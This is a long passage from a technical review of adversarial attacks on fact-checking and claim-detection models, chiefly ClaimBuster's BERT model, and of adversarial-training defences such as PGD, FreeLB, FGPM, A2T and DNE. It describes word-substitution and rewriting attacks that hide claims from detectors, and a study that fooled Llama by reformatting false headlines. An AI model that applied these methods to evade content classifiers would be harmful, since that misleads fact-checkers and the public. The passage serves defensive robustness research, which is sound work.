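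One of the four systems was ClaimBuster, but the attack targeted the component that matches claims with published fact-checks, not the check-worthiness score. Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as an error, so a rewrite could succeed just by keeping the matcher from finding the relevant fact-check. This is a real weakness in a fact-checking pipeline, but it doesn't apply to a check-worthiness model, which doesn't look anything up.

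The comparison with older attacks also favours rewriting. TextFooler and the others need scores, which these systems didn't provide, so the researchers ran them on a substitute model and then tried the results on the real system. Such transfer attacks, with 10 attempts, are far from the conditions the older methods were designed for.

Bethany and colleagues checked more carefully than most that rewrites kept the original meaning. They tuned their automatic filters on 200 pairs judged by three people, and at the chosen settings the filters accepted no rewrite that the people had rejected. But the judges' instructions allowed differences in the level of detail if the fundamental idea stayed the same. A rewrite that drops "in one child in ten" from a claim about a cough syrup might pass that test, though a fact-checker would call it a different claim.

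They also found an easy partial defence. Their rewrites were harder to read than the originals, and simplifying each text before the system processed it reduced the attack's effectiveness by up to 65.18%. A claim detector could try this too, although simplification might remove details that make a claim check-worthy.

Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, turned 5,000 false headlines into multiple-choice questions, translation requests and long texts to summarise, then gave them to a small version of the language model Llama. They report attack success rates of 98% to 100%, counting an attack as successful if the model carried out the task without objecting to the false content. These rates don't measure classification, because the model wasn't asked to classify anything. When they asked it directly whether a headline contained misinformation, Llama recognised 53% of the false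 headlines and 69% of the true ones, which is not much better than guessing.

The same study found that Llama did far better when it could compare each text against a store of known false headlines, recognising between 95% and 99% of the false content in the altered formats. This is close to a best case, because the store contained the very headlines the test texts were made from. The result suggests that matching against past fact-checks can still work after a text has been translated or summarised, but not that it would help with a new claim.

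These threats can't yet be ranked in a single order because, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, research on attacks against fact-checking lacks standard models, measures and limits on changes to the text. If an attacker can only post, with few attempts and no scores, rewriting by a language model is probably the greater danger. It also requires no special software, since anyone can ask a chatbot to rephrase something. If an attacker has a free key and access to scores, word substitution remains a serious threat on short sentences. When Przybyła, McGill and Saggion raised their limit to 250 queries, a word-level beam search began to show its advantage. Defenders should test against both attacks, because a model that resists one may not resist the other.

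### Evidence on claim detectors themselves

There seems to be no published attack test on a model that scores check-worthiness, whether a BERT classifier or a large language model. Meng and colleagues noted the danger in 2020 but left the defence for future work. The 2024 CheckThat! lab ran a check-worthiness task and an attack competition, but none of the competition's five tasks covered check-worthiness. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis, covers detecting check-worthy claims in one chapter and adversarial attacks in the next, but its attacks are on fact-checking models.

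ClaimBuster's 2020 model is almost certainly vulnerable too. It is built on BERT, and Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion expect their results for BERT to apply to other systems built on it. An attacker making a few hundred queries per sentence would very likely find some word swaps that move the model's score across 0.5.

The size of the effect is much harder to predict. The propaganda results are the best guide, but they may overstate the problem. BERT's F1 on propaganda is 0.64, while ClaimBuster's 2020 model reached about 0.83 on check-worthy sentences. A model with a lower F1 probably has more sentences close to its decision boundary, where a small change is enough to flip the decision. The tests could also understate the danger, because they all require a changed decision, and an attacker who only wants to push a claim out of a daily top 20 can succeed without one.

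The fact-verification results transfer least well to claim detection. In fact verification, the classifier takes a claim and its evidence as input, and BODEGA lets the attacker alter both. Changing a single date can also change the correct answer. A claim about a film from 1987 is about as check-worthy as the same claim about 1986, so changing the date should barely affect a claim detector's score. If the score did fall, that would be an error, but the attacker would have published a different claim. The biased-news results are also a poor guide, because the labels describe the source and an attacker has hundreds of words to change.

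Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion suggest that a classifier which only sets priorities for human reviewers is likely to be more robust than one that makes the final decision. ClaimBuster works this way. The argument holds for flooding, because fact-checkers can ignore trivial remarks on the list, but it fails for hidden claims, because fact-checkers can't correct the score of a sentence that never reaches the list.

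A first direct test would need little computing time. BODEGA accepts any binary classifier that outputs a score, and ClaimBuster's training code and labelled sentences are public. BERT-ATTACK needed about 80 queries per propaganda sentence against BERT, so a similar attack on 400 debate sentences would take around 32,000 queries. Even BeamAttack, which searches much more widely, processed 416 propaganda sentences in 87 minutes. Checking the altered sentences by hand would probably take longer than the attack.

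## Adversarial training on word vectors, as ClaimBuster did it

If an attack test showed that ClaimBuster's model was easy to fool, its builders would already have part of a defence. They trained the 2020 model with a form of adversarial training, although their aim was better accuracy on ordinary sentences. Their method shifts the word vectors inside the model, not the words themselves, in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

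### Training on the worst nearby input

Ordinary training changes the model's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the labelled sentences. A sentence's loss grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. ClaimBuster's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the toy sentence "The mayor cut funding for the city's libraries" is check-worthy and scores 0.81. Its loss is −ln 0.81, or 0.21. If the score fell to 0.38, the loss would be 0.97.

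Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each sentence within some limit. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a comparison of defences against word substitution, write the objective like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

$X$ stands for the word vectors of the text $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The perturbation $\delta$ is added to the word vectors, and its norm can be at most $\epsilon$. The maximum inside the brackets is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause while the weights stay fixed. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The minimum outside is over the weights, so training minimizes the average of this worst-case loss.

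The perturbed vectors must stay within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the originals. Because vectors, unlike words, can change by a tiny amount in any direction, the developer can use calculus to search the ball for the point where the classifier's loss is highest. No formula gives the exact maximum for a neural network, so every method in this family approximates it.

### One step along the gradient

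Meng and colleagues approximate the maximum with a single step. They credit the technique to Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced it for image classifiers in 2014, and to Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, who applied it to text in 2016 using an older type of network.

The approximation treats the loss as a straight slope near the original vectors. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, then

$$L(X+\delta) \approx L(X) + g\cdot\delta$$

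and the perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that raises the right-hand side most points the same way as the gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

A simplified model might have only two numbers to perturb, with a loss gradient of (3, 4) and a permitted perturbation length of 2. Dividing the gradient by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by 2 gives a perturbation of (1.2, 1.6). The estimated rise in the loss is 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, the largest for any perturbation of that length. Putting the whole change into the second number would give 8, and putting it into the first would give 6.

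The formula divides by the gradient's length, so every sentence gets a full-size perturbation. A sentence that scores 0.9999 has a very small gradient because its loss is close to zero, but its perturbation is as long as that of a sentence that scores 0.81.

Adding random noise to the vectors would be simpler, but Meng and colleagues rejected it because Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had found it far less effective at improving a model. Much of the difference comes from the number of dimensions. Each of ClaimBuster's word vectors has 768, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity to the gradient of only about 1/√768, or 0.04. A random step therefore changes the loss by about a twenty-fifth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it lowers the loss.

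The straight-slope estimate gets worse as the step gets longer, because the loss of a real network curves. The loss may rise for a short distance along the gradient and then fall again, so a step that is too long can pass the peak and land at a point where the model does better than it did at the start. Meng and colleagues illustrate this problem and address it by limiting the size of the step.

### ClaimBuster's training loop

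The team's algorithm goes through the training data in small batches and does the following with each one:

1. It converts the sentences into vectors and runs them through the model (the first forward pass), which gives the ordinary loss $L_{\text{reg}}$.
2. It calculates the gradient of that loss with respect to the token vectors and scales it to a length of 2.0 to get the perturbation.
3. It adds the perturbation to the vectors and runs them through the model again (the second forward pass), which gives the adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$. The labels stay the same.
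4. It adds the two losses, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 on the second, and changes the model's weights to reduce the sum:

$$L = L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

If the toy sentence scores 0.81 before the perturbation and 0.52 after it, the two losses are 0.21 and 0.65, and the weighted sum is 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.65, or about 0.28. Most of the total comes from the unaltered sentence. Li and colleagues' objective has no separate term for unaltered text, so it puts all the weight on the worst case. A weight of 0.1 makes sense for a team that mainly wants accuracy on ordinary sentences, but a team that wants a defence should try higher values.

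The perturbations change throughout training. Each weight update changes the gradient, so the next perturbation is in the direction the model is now most sensitive to.

ClaimBuster's training keeps the table of word vectors fixed, as BERT's original training left it, so it can't move "trimmed" closer to its synonym "cut". It can only make the later layers less sensitive to the difference between them.

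### Discrepancies to resolve before reusing the method

The paper's formula for the perturbation appears to have the wrong sign. In its notation,

$$r_{adv} = -\epsilon\,\frac{\omega}{\|\omega\|_2}, \qquad \omega = \nabla_m\big(-\log p(y\mid s;\theta)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, $s$ is the input vectors, and $m$ is the part of those vectors that the team chose to perturb. The expression in brackets is the loss, so $\omega$ is its gradient, and the minus sign in front of $\epsilon$ reverses the direction. With a gradient of (3, 4) and a size of 2, the printed formula gives (−1.2, −1.6), which lowers the estimated loss by 10. A model that trained on such inputs would be practising on easier sentences.

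Meng and colleagues clearly meant the opposite, since they define the perturbation as the one that maximises the loss. The formula probably has one minus sign too many, and would be correct if $\omega$ were the gradient of $\log p$ instead of $-\log p$. The error may exist only in the paper, but anyone reusing the method needs the sign to be right in the code. The repository for ClaimBuster's *Claim Spotting* includes code for the adversarial version, and a simple way to test any copy is to check that the perturbation raises the loss on a few hundred sentences. The test should use a very small step, because a large one can lower the loss even when the sign is right.

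A second discrepancy concerns which vectors to perturb. Meng and colleagues tried all seven combinations of BERT's token, position and segment vectors (the segment vector marks the padding). They say they chose setting 6, which perturbs only the token vectors, and their main results match the figures for that setting. But their table of training parameters lists setting 5, which perturbs only the segment vectors, so anyone who copied the table would not be following the method described in the text.

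According to the printed formulas, the choice of which vectors to perturb shouldn't matter. The model adds the three vectors, so a small change to any one of them has the same effect on the sum. The gradient and the perturbation are therefore the same in all seven settings. Yet the F1 on check-worthy sentences ranged from 0.824 to 0.839. Either the code differs from the formulas, or much of that range is random variation between training runs.

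### What the training gained on debate sentences

The team measured the effect on 9,674 sentences from presidential debates, of which 2,764 were check-worthy. They used four-fold cross-validation, dividing the sentences into four parts and testing on each part in turn with a model trained on the other three. They compared the adversarially trained model with a BERT model of the same design that had ordinary training. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for check-worthy sentences and the F1 for the rest.

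| | Ordinary BERT | Adversarially trained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.8777 | 0.8873 |
| Precision, check-worthy sentences | 0.8149 | 0.8445 |
| Recall, check-worthy sentences | 0.8379 | 0.8329 |
| F1, check-worthy sentences | 0.8263 | 0.8386 |

The adversarially trained model wrongly flagged about 424 sentences, compared with 526 for ordinary BERT, and missed about 14 more check-worthy ones. Journalists would probably accept that tradeoff. But the improvement is all in precision, while the attacker in the threat model mainly aims to hide claims, which lowers recall.

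The F1 improvement of 4.70 points in the paper's abstract is the gain over an older type of network. Ordinary BERT accounts for 3.74 of those points, and adversarial training adds the other 0.96.

Even 0.96 may overstate the gain, because Meng and colleagues picked the best of the seven settings using the same cross-validation they report. The average macro F1 over all seven is 0.883, a gain of only about half a point, and the worst setting did no better than ordinary BERT. The adversarial model also had up to 10 passes through the training data, while ordinary BERT had five, so some of the gain could come from longer training. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of passes and repeat each run with several random starting points.

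A small gain of this kind is still plausible. With fewer than 10,000 training sentences, a network as large as BERT can overfit, memorising peculiarities of those sentences that don't help with new ones. Perturbing the vectors makes memorising harder, because the model never receives exactly the same input twice. Techniques that reduce overfitting are called regularisation, and Meng and colleagues describe their use of adversarial training this way.

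The results on the 2019 CheckThat! competition data say little about the method, because the team didn't report ordinary BERT there. They do show how far a ranking can differ from a set of labels. After training on the competition's own data, the adversarial model flagged only six of the 7,079 test sentences, and three of the six were correct, out of 136 that it should have found. Yet it ranked the sentences almost as well as the winning entry, with a mean average precision of 0.1625 against 0.1660. (This measure is higher when check-worthy sentences come nearer the top of the list.)

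The 2020 results are evidence that the model generalises slightly better to new, unaltered sentences. They are not evidence of security, because none of these experiments involved an attack and a model can generalise better without becoming more secure. The abstract of the 2024 journal version, also by Meng and colleagues, mentions no robustness test either.

### Why a ball of vectors is a poor match for a set of synonyms

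There is good reason to think this training still helps against synonym swaps. The effect of replacing a word depends roughly on the distance between the two word vectors and on how sensitive the model is in that direction. Training against the worst direction makes the model less sensitive, which should weaken every swap, including those not on any synonym list, so the defender doesn't need to guess which synonyms the attacker will use. If training halved the sensitivity in the toy example, replacing "cut" with "trimmed" would lower the score from 0.81 to about 0.68 instead of 0.52.

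But the training only covers points inside the ball, and real synonyms may be outside it. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, "trimmed" is 0.34 away from "cut", a change of (−0.30, 0.17), and "reduced" is 0.32 away. A ball of radius 0.2 around "cut" contains neither word, so the model could learn to score the sentence correctly everywhere in that ball and still fail on "trimmed".

Increasing the radius to 0.4 brings in both synonyms, but it also brings in points that match no word. The worst point in the larger ball is one of these, at about (−0.39, 0.10) from "cut", where the score would be 0.45. BERT's table holds a limited number of tokens scattered through 768 dimensions, so almost every point in the ball corresponds to nothing a person could type. The model then uses part of its capacity to resist inputs that no attacker can produce.

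A larger ball may also contain words that are not synonyms. Ordinary word vectors put opposites close together, so a ball around "cut" that reaches "trimmed" might also reach "restored", and training would push the model to treat all three alike. This could be a serious problem for a sentiment classifier. It matters less in claim detection, because "The mayor restored funding for the city's libraries" is about as check-worthy as the original. Words that turn a claim into something else are the main concern. If the ball around "cut" included "discussed", the model would learn to give a high score to a sentence that should not get one.

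The ball also has the wrong shape for word substitutions. An attacker changes a few words by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas the gradient method usually changes every word a little, including names and numbers, which are off limits under the threat model. If the limit applies to the whole sentence, as in Li and colleagues' formula, the radius also has to grow with the number of swaps. Four replacements at a distance of 0.34 each put the sentence 0.68 away from the original, because distances in separate words combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

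Adding numbers to the original vectors can't reproduce some synonym substitutions, however large the radius. For example, if an attacker replaces a one-token word with a rare synonym that BERT splits into three tokens, the sentence gains two vectors and all the later tokens move two places along.

These mismatches make it hard to predict from theory how well the method protects a model. Training on real substitutions avoids most of them but depends on having the right list of synonyms.

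### Taking several steps instead of one

One way to improve the search inside the ball is to take several short steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Li and colleagues give the rule for this method, projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

The step length is $\alpha$, and $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient at the current point. If a step leaves the ball, the projection $\Pi$ shortens the perturbation until it is back on the surface.

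With the toy gradient of (3, 4) again, a radius of 2 and steps of length 1, the first step goes to (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient there is (4, 3), the second step adds (0.8, 0.6) and reaches (1.4, 1.4), which is just inside the ball. If the gradient there is (1, 0), the third step reaches (2.4, 1.4), which is 2.78 from the start, so the program scales it back to about (1.73, 1.01). The single-step method would have gone to (1.2, 1.6), using only the gradient at the starting point.

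FreeLB, a 2020 method for language models, also takes several steps, but it trains on the points along the way as well as the last one. TA-VAT and InfoBERT, both also from 2020, add further refinements. InfoBERT's developers designed it to resist attacks, but most earlier research on this kind of training aimed to improve ordinary accuracy, as ClaimBuster's team did. Li and colleagues tested all of these methods by training BERT with each one on two collections, short news items sorted by topic and long film reviews, and attacking 1,000 texts from each collection.

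The attackers could choose from up to 50 replacements per word and could change at most 30% of the words in a news item (44 words on average) and 10% of the words in a review (208 words on average). The table gives accuracy in per cent. Li and colleagues made FreeLB++ from FreeLB by removing its limit on the size of the perturbation and taking more steps.

| Training | News, unaltered | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-ATTACK | Reviews, unaltered | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-ATTACK |
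|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

Every method helped against both attacks, and only InfoBERT lost any accuracy on unaltered text, a tenth of a point on the reviews. So training on vectors gives partial protection against word substitution, even though it never uses a synonym list. TextFooler still turned 46% of the FreeLB++ model's correct answers on news into errors, compared with 79.6% for ordinary BERT. It needed more queries against FreeLB++, about 419 per text instead of 317, but someone with a free API key could send that many.

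FreeLB++ was much better than the other methods in three of the four attack tests, but it did slightly worse than plain FreeLB against BERT-ATTACK on news. Testing only with TextFooler would have given too favourable an impression of it.

Li and colleagues also varied the radius on the news items, which is a fairly direct test of whether a small ball misses the synonyms. These are the accuracies under attack:

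| Radius | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-ATTACK | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

With PGD and a radius of 0.01, which Li and colleagues describe as typical, accuracy under TextFooler was barely above the 19.1% for ordinary BERT. Increasing the radius to 0.1 doubled that accuracy, as one would expect if most replacements lie outside the smaller radius. Removing the limit gave the same results as a radius of 1, because the number and length of the steps already restrict how far the perturbation can go. For instance, thirty steps of length 0.1 can't go further than 3.

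FreeLB's accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 95.4% to 94.9% as the radius grew from 0.01 to 1, and its accuracy under BERT-ATTACK was highest with the smallest radius. The paper therefore oversimplifies when it describes both as rising with the radius.

FreeLB++'s ordinary accuracy peaked at five steps, and its accuracy under attack peaked at 30. Li and colleagues suggest that with too many steps, the perturbed inputs become too unlike real text to be worth learning from. Thirty steps also require roughly thirty times as many passes through the model for each batch as ordinary training. That might be too much for a very large dataset, but ClaimBuster's has fewer than 10,000 sentences.

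The developers of FreeLB++ reported these results in 2021, and neither task is claim detection. The attacks used automatic similarity filters, so some successful attacks probably changed the text's meaning, and every model's true accuracy under attack may be higher. The ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that a wider search gives more protection.

ClaimBuster's perturbation size of 2.0 looks large beside these radii. If the two papers measure size in the same way, ClaimBuster's ball may well be wide enough to include many synonyms. Its weakness as a defence would then come from covering the whole distance in a single step, though the linear estimate is least reliable that far out, and from giving the adversarial loss only a tenth of the weight of the ordinary loss.

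A team adapting the method could choose the radius by measuring the distance, in the detector's own word vectors, between each word in its reviewed synonym sets and each permitted replacement. It could try one radius that covers about half of these replacements and another that covers about nine in ten. For a limit on the whole sentence, it would multiply the radius by the square root of the number of swaps allowed. A 20-word sentence allows four swaps under the one-in-five rule, so the radius would double. The team could then train one model with a single step and another with ten or more, test several values of the weight, and attack each model with the same beam search it used on the original.

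## Adversarial training on substituted words

A team can train on sentences that an attacker could write, instead of perturbing word vectors. The simplest way is to attack the trained model, add the successful examples to the training data with their original labels, and train the model again. For the toy detector, "The mayor trimmed financing for the city's libraries" would go into the training data as a check-worthy sentence.

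### Retraining on a fixed set of examples

Jin and colleagues tested adversarial training with TextFooler and BERT in what they call a preliminary experiment. They attacked the training texts, added the altered texts that fooled BERT to the training set, trained a new BERT model on the larger set and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews, and from 4.0% to 8.3% on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. TextFooler also had to change 21.0% of the words in each review, up from 16.7%. The paper doesn't report the retrained model's accuracy on unaltered text.

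Li and colleagues got larger gains from the same idea on short news items. BERT's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 38.6% under TextFooler and from 27.2% to 42.9% under BERT-ATTACK, while its accuracy on unaltered text fell by only 0.1 points, to 94.4%. Part of the difference is probably because only Li and colleagues limited how many words the attacker could change.

A fixed set of examples becomes outdated because each one exploits a weakness in a particular set of weights, and retraining changes those weights. Other swaps then become the easiest way to fool the model. The toy detector might learn to score "trimmed financing" at 0.80 but still score "slashed money" at 0.41.

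Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, report figures that show how large this effect can be. They trained BERT with their own method, A2T, and tested it on saved examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT model. They also ran fresh attacks on the new model. These are the results with TextFooler:

| | Saved examples the new model got right | Success rate of a fresh attack |
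|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 94.0% | 66.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 87.2% | 57.9% |
| Short film reviews | 57.6% | 90.6% |

A team that tested its adversarially trained detector only on the old adversarial examples would badly overestimate the protection. The team needs new attacks for testing, and probably during training too.

### Finding substitutions with the gradient

Query-based attacks take a lot of computation to run throughout training. TextFooler made 166 queries per brief film review. At that rate, attacking each of ClaimBuster's 9,674 debate sentences once would take about 1.6 million runs of the model, compared with 9,674 for one pass of ordinary training. That may be tolerable for a dataset this small, but it soon becomes impractical for larger ones.

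Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, avoid most of these queries by estimating the effect of each swap. Their attack, FGPM, takes a word $w_i$ with synonym set $S(w_i)$ and picks the synonym

$$\hat{w}_i^{*}=\arg\max_{\hat{w}\in S(w_i)}\ (\hat{w}-w_i)\cdot\nabla_{w_i}J$$

where $J$ is the training loss, $\nabla_{w_i}J$ is its gradient with respect to the word's vector, and $\hat{w}-w_i$ is the difference between the two word vectors. The product equals the length of the gradient times the distance that the synonym lies along the gradient's direction, which is why the method has "projection" in its name.

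In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the loss gradient at "cut" is (−0.76, 0.19). Moving to "trimmed" changes the vector by (−0.30, 0.17), so the estimated rise in the loss is 0.228 + 0.032 = 0.26. The same calculation for "reduced" gives about 0.05. The actual rises are 0.44 for "trimmed" and 0.05 for "reduced". The estimate for "trimmed" is too low because the loss curves upwards, but the estimates still rank the two synonyms correctly, and the attack requires only the correct ranking.

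FGPM does this for every word in the text and makes the single swap with the highest product. It then recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label flips or it has replaced 25% of the words, the limit Wang and colleagues set. The synonyms always come from the original word's list, so repeated swaps in one position can't drift further and further from its meaning. Each list contains every word within a distance of 0.5 in a counter-fitted table.

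FGPM replaces a query for every candidate synonym with one gradient calculation. Wang and colleagues say that it is about 20 times faster than the next fastest synonym attack, based on total running times over nine combinations of dataset and model. For single combinations, the ratio ranged from about 12 to 77. On the AG's News dataset, FGPM took 29 seconds to attack 200 texts against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. At that speed, one pass through the dataset's 120,000 training texts would take just under five hours. The next fastest attack would take four and a half days, and PWWS more than six months.

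Despite its speed, FGPM is only slightly weaker than the other attacks. It reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 31.0%, compared with 30.0% for PWWS and 26.5% for a slow genetic attack. FGPM needs the model's weights, which the service's own team has.

### Logit pairing

Wang and colleagues built a training scheme, ATFL, around this attack. It generates a new altered version $x_{adv}$ of each text $x$ from the current weights, and minimises

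$$\alpha J(x,y)+(1-\alpha)J(x_{adv},y)+\lambda\,\lVert F(x)-F(x_{adv})\rVert$$

The first two terms are the losses on the original and altered texts. The last term, logit pairing, penalises any difference between the model's raw outputs $F$ for the two versions. These outputs are called logits, and in a claim detector they are $z_0$ and $z_1$. Wang and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to 0.5.

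The toy sentence scores 0.81 before the attack and 0.38 after it, so the losses are 0.21 and 0.97. If the two raw outputs move by equal amounts in opposite directions, each changes by 0.97, and the distance between the original and attacked output pairs is 1.37. The total is 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 1.37, or about 1.28, and the pairing term contributes more than half of it.

Logit pairing looks well suited to a service that ranks claims. In the earlier example, a claim dropped out of the daily top 20 when its score fell from 0.97 to 0.955. The ordinary loss rises by only 0.016, so training on the altered sentence barely corrects the model. If the outputs move in the same way as before, the pairing term adds about 0.15. A team using FGPM for this purpose should run it to the word limit instead of stopping when the label flips.

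The table shows results under the genetic attack before and after ATFL. Wang and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under attack on 200 texts from each set.

| Data and model | Under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News, convolutional network | 30.0% → 88.0% | 92.3% → 91.8% |
| AG's News, LSTM | 26.5% → 88.0% | 92.6% → 92.0% |
| Yahoo questions, convolutional network | 3.5% → 62.5% | 72.3% → 71.0% |
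| Yahoo questions, LSTM | 5.5% → 67.5% | 75.1% → 74.2% |

Pairing accounts for some of this gain. Without it, training on FGPM examples brought the convolutional network to 75.0% on AG's News and the LSTM to 83.0%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Several variations that work well on images did not help. One of them, TRADES, left the convolutional network at 29.0%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

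The figures after training are remarkably good, but there are reasons for caution. The training uses the same distance limit for synonyms as the genetic attack, which an overlapping group of researchers developed, so training and testing involved much the same kinds of words. An attacker with another source of synonyms might do better. Wang and colleagues also did not test a transformer. Using FGPM with BERT requires deciding how to handle synonyms that BERT splits into several tokens, because they have no single vector to compare with the original word's. A team could restrict the training attack to one-token synonyms, but it should then test the model with longer ones as well.

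### Attacking once per pass

Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for Attacking to Training, for BERT and RoBERTa. The attack uses another neural network to compare sentences, and that network is hard to fit on a graphics card alongside a large model in training. A2T therefore alternates between attacking and training. It trains the model for one ordinary pass, then attacks it before each of three further passes and mixes the new examples with the original data. It stops attacking once the number of successful examples reaches 20% of the training set's size. Larger shares did not make the model more robust.

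The attack is similar to TextFooler but uses less time and memory. It ranks words by the size of the gradient instead of by deletion, and stores each word's nearest neighbours in advance. It checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT that needs about a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's encoder. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

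That is still about six seconds per review. If 42.9% of attacks succeed, as they did on ordinary BERT, collecting 4,000 examples from a training set of 20,000 reviews takes about 9,300 attempts, or more than 15 hours on similar hardware. The search also takes longer as the model improves. At the 12.7% success rate measured after training, attacking all 20,000 reviews would produce only about 2,500 examples. Debate sentences are roughly a tenth as long as these reviews, and there are fewer of them, so a claim detector would need far less time.

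The protection depended heavily on the length of the text. These are attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T:

| Attack | Long film reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% |

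Ordinary accuracy rose slightly on both, from 94.0% to 94.5% on the long reviews and from 85.4% to 85.6% on the short ones.

On long reviews, A2T also defends a model against attacks the model was not trained on, as Yoo and Qi conclude, but on short reviews the improvement against TextFooler, PWWS and BAE was under two percentage points. This is worrying for claim detection, because a debate sentence is about as long as a short review. The accuracy of the model trained on short reviews also fell from 90.6% to 88.5% on Yelp reviews.

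The most likely explanation is that A2T trains on mild substitutions. Yoo and Qi deliberately gave it strict similarity rules, so its attacks succeeded on only 20.9% of short reviews, and training never included the looser replacements that TextFooler makes. Many of those replacements are unfair, so some of TextFooler's remaining successes may not be errors by the model. A claim detector's team should probably train with the full reviewed synonym sets it uses for testing, not a stricter selection.

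Some of A2T's benefit also comes from more varied training text. Yoo and Qi tried translating reviews into German and back, which adds rewordings without attacking the classifier. On long reviews, this alone reduced the success rate of A2T's own attack from 42.9% to 33.1%. On short reviews, it made little difference.

Code for A2T is public, and *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a package that includes 16 ready-made attacks and training tools. A first experiment on ClaimBuster's data would therefore need little new programming.

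### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Methods that train on mixtures of synonyms combine features of vector-based and word-based training. They search a continuous space, as ClaimBuster's method does, but they build that space from a word's synonyms.

The space is the convex hull of the synonyms' vectors, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all. Every point in it is a weighted average:

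$$\hat{v}=\sum_j w_j\,v_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

Suppose "cut" is at (0, 0) and has two synonyms, "trimmed" at (−0.30, 0.17) and "reduced" at (0.02, 0.32). Their hull is the triangle with these three points as corners. Weights of 0.2 on "cut", 0.5 on "trimmed" and 0.3 on "reduced" give the point (−0.144, 0.181), where the toy detector would score the sentence 0.67. In this simple model, the lowest score in the triangle is 0.52, at the corner for "trimmed". The lowest score in the ball of radius 0.4 is 0.45, at a point outside the triangle, so training on the triangle doesn't include that point.

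Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, call their version ASCC. For each batch of texts, it takes ten steps to find the weights that change the model's prediction most, then trains the model to resist that mixture. In a real network the worst point may be an even blend of several synonyms, which nobody can type, so ASCC subtracts a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread:

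$$H(w)=-\sum_j w_j\ln w_j$$

Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.03. Weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and a single word with all the weight has an entropy of zero. The penalty therefore pushes the search towards real words. In one test, removing the penalty reduced a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS from 75.7% to 61.6%.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, draw the starting weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of non-negative numbers that add up to one. A setting controls whether most mixtures are close to a single word or blend several. Their method, DNE, then moves the mixture in the direction that raises the loss and trains on the points along the way.

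When the trained model classifies a text, DNE again mixes each word with its synonyms, 16 times, and combines the 16 predictions. If an attacker has already replaced "cut" with "trimmed", the mixtures will contain synonyms of "trimmed", which may not be on the list for "cut". DNE therefore also trains on synonyms of synonyms, with smaller weights. Leaving them out lowered accuracy under a genetic attack by 45 points on long film reviews. However, meaning can drift over two steps, for example from "cut" to "trimmed" to "decorated".

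The table gives accuracy under genetic attacks before and after training. Zhou and colleagues' attack was the harder one because it could also use words that did not fit the context.

| Method, model and data | Under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ASCC, LSTM, long film reviews | 1.0% → 79.0% | 88.5% → 82.5% |
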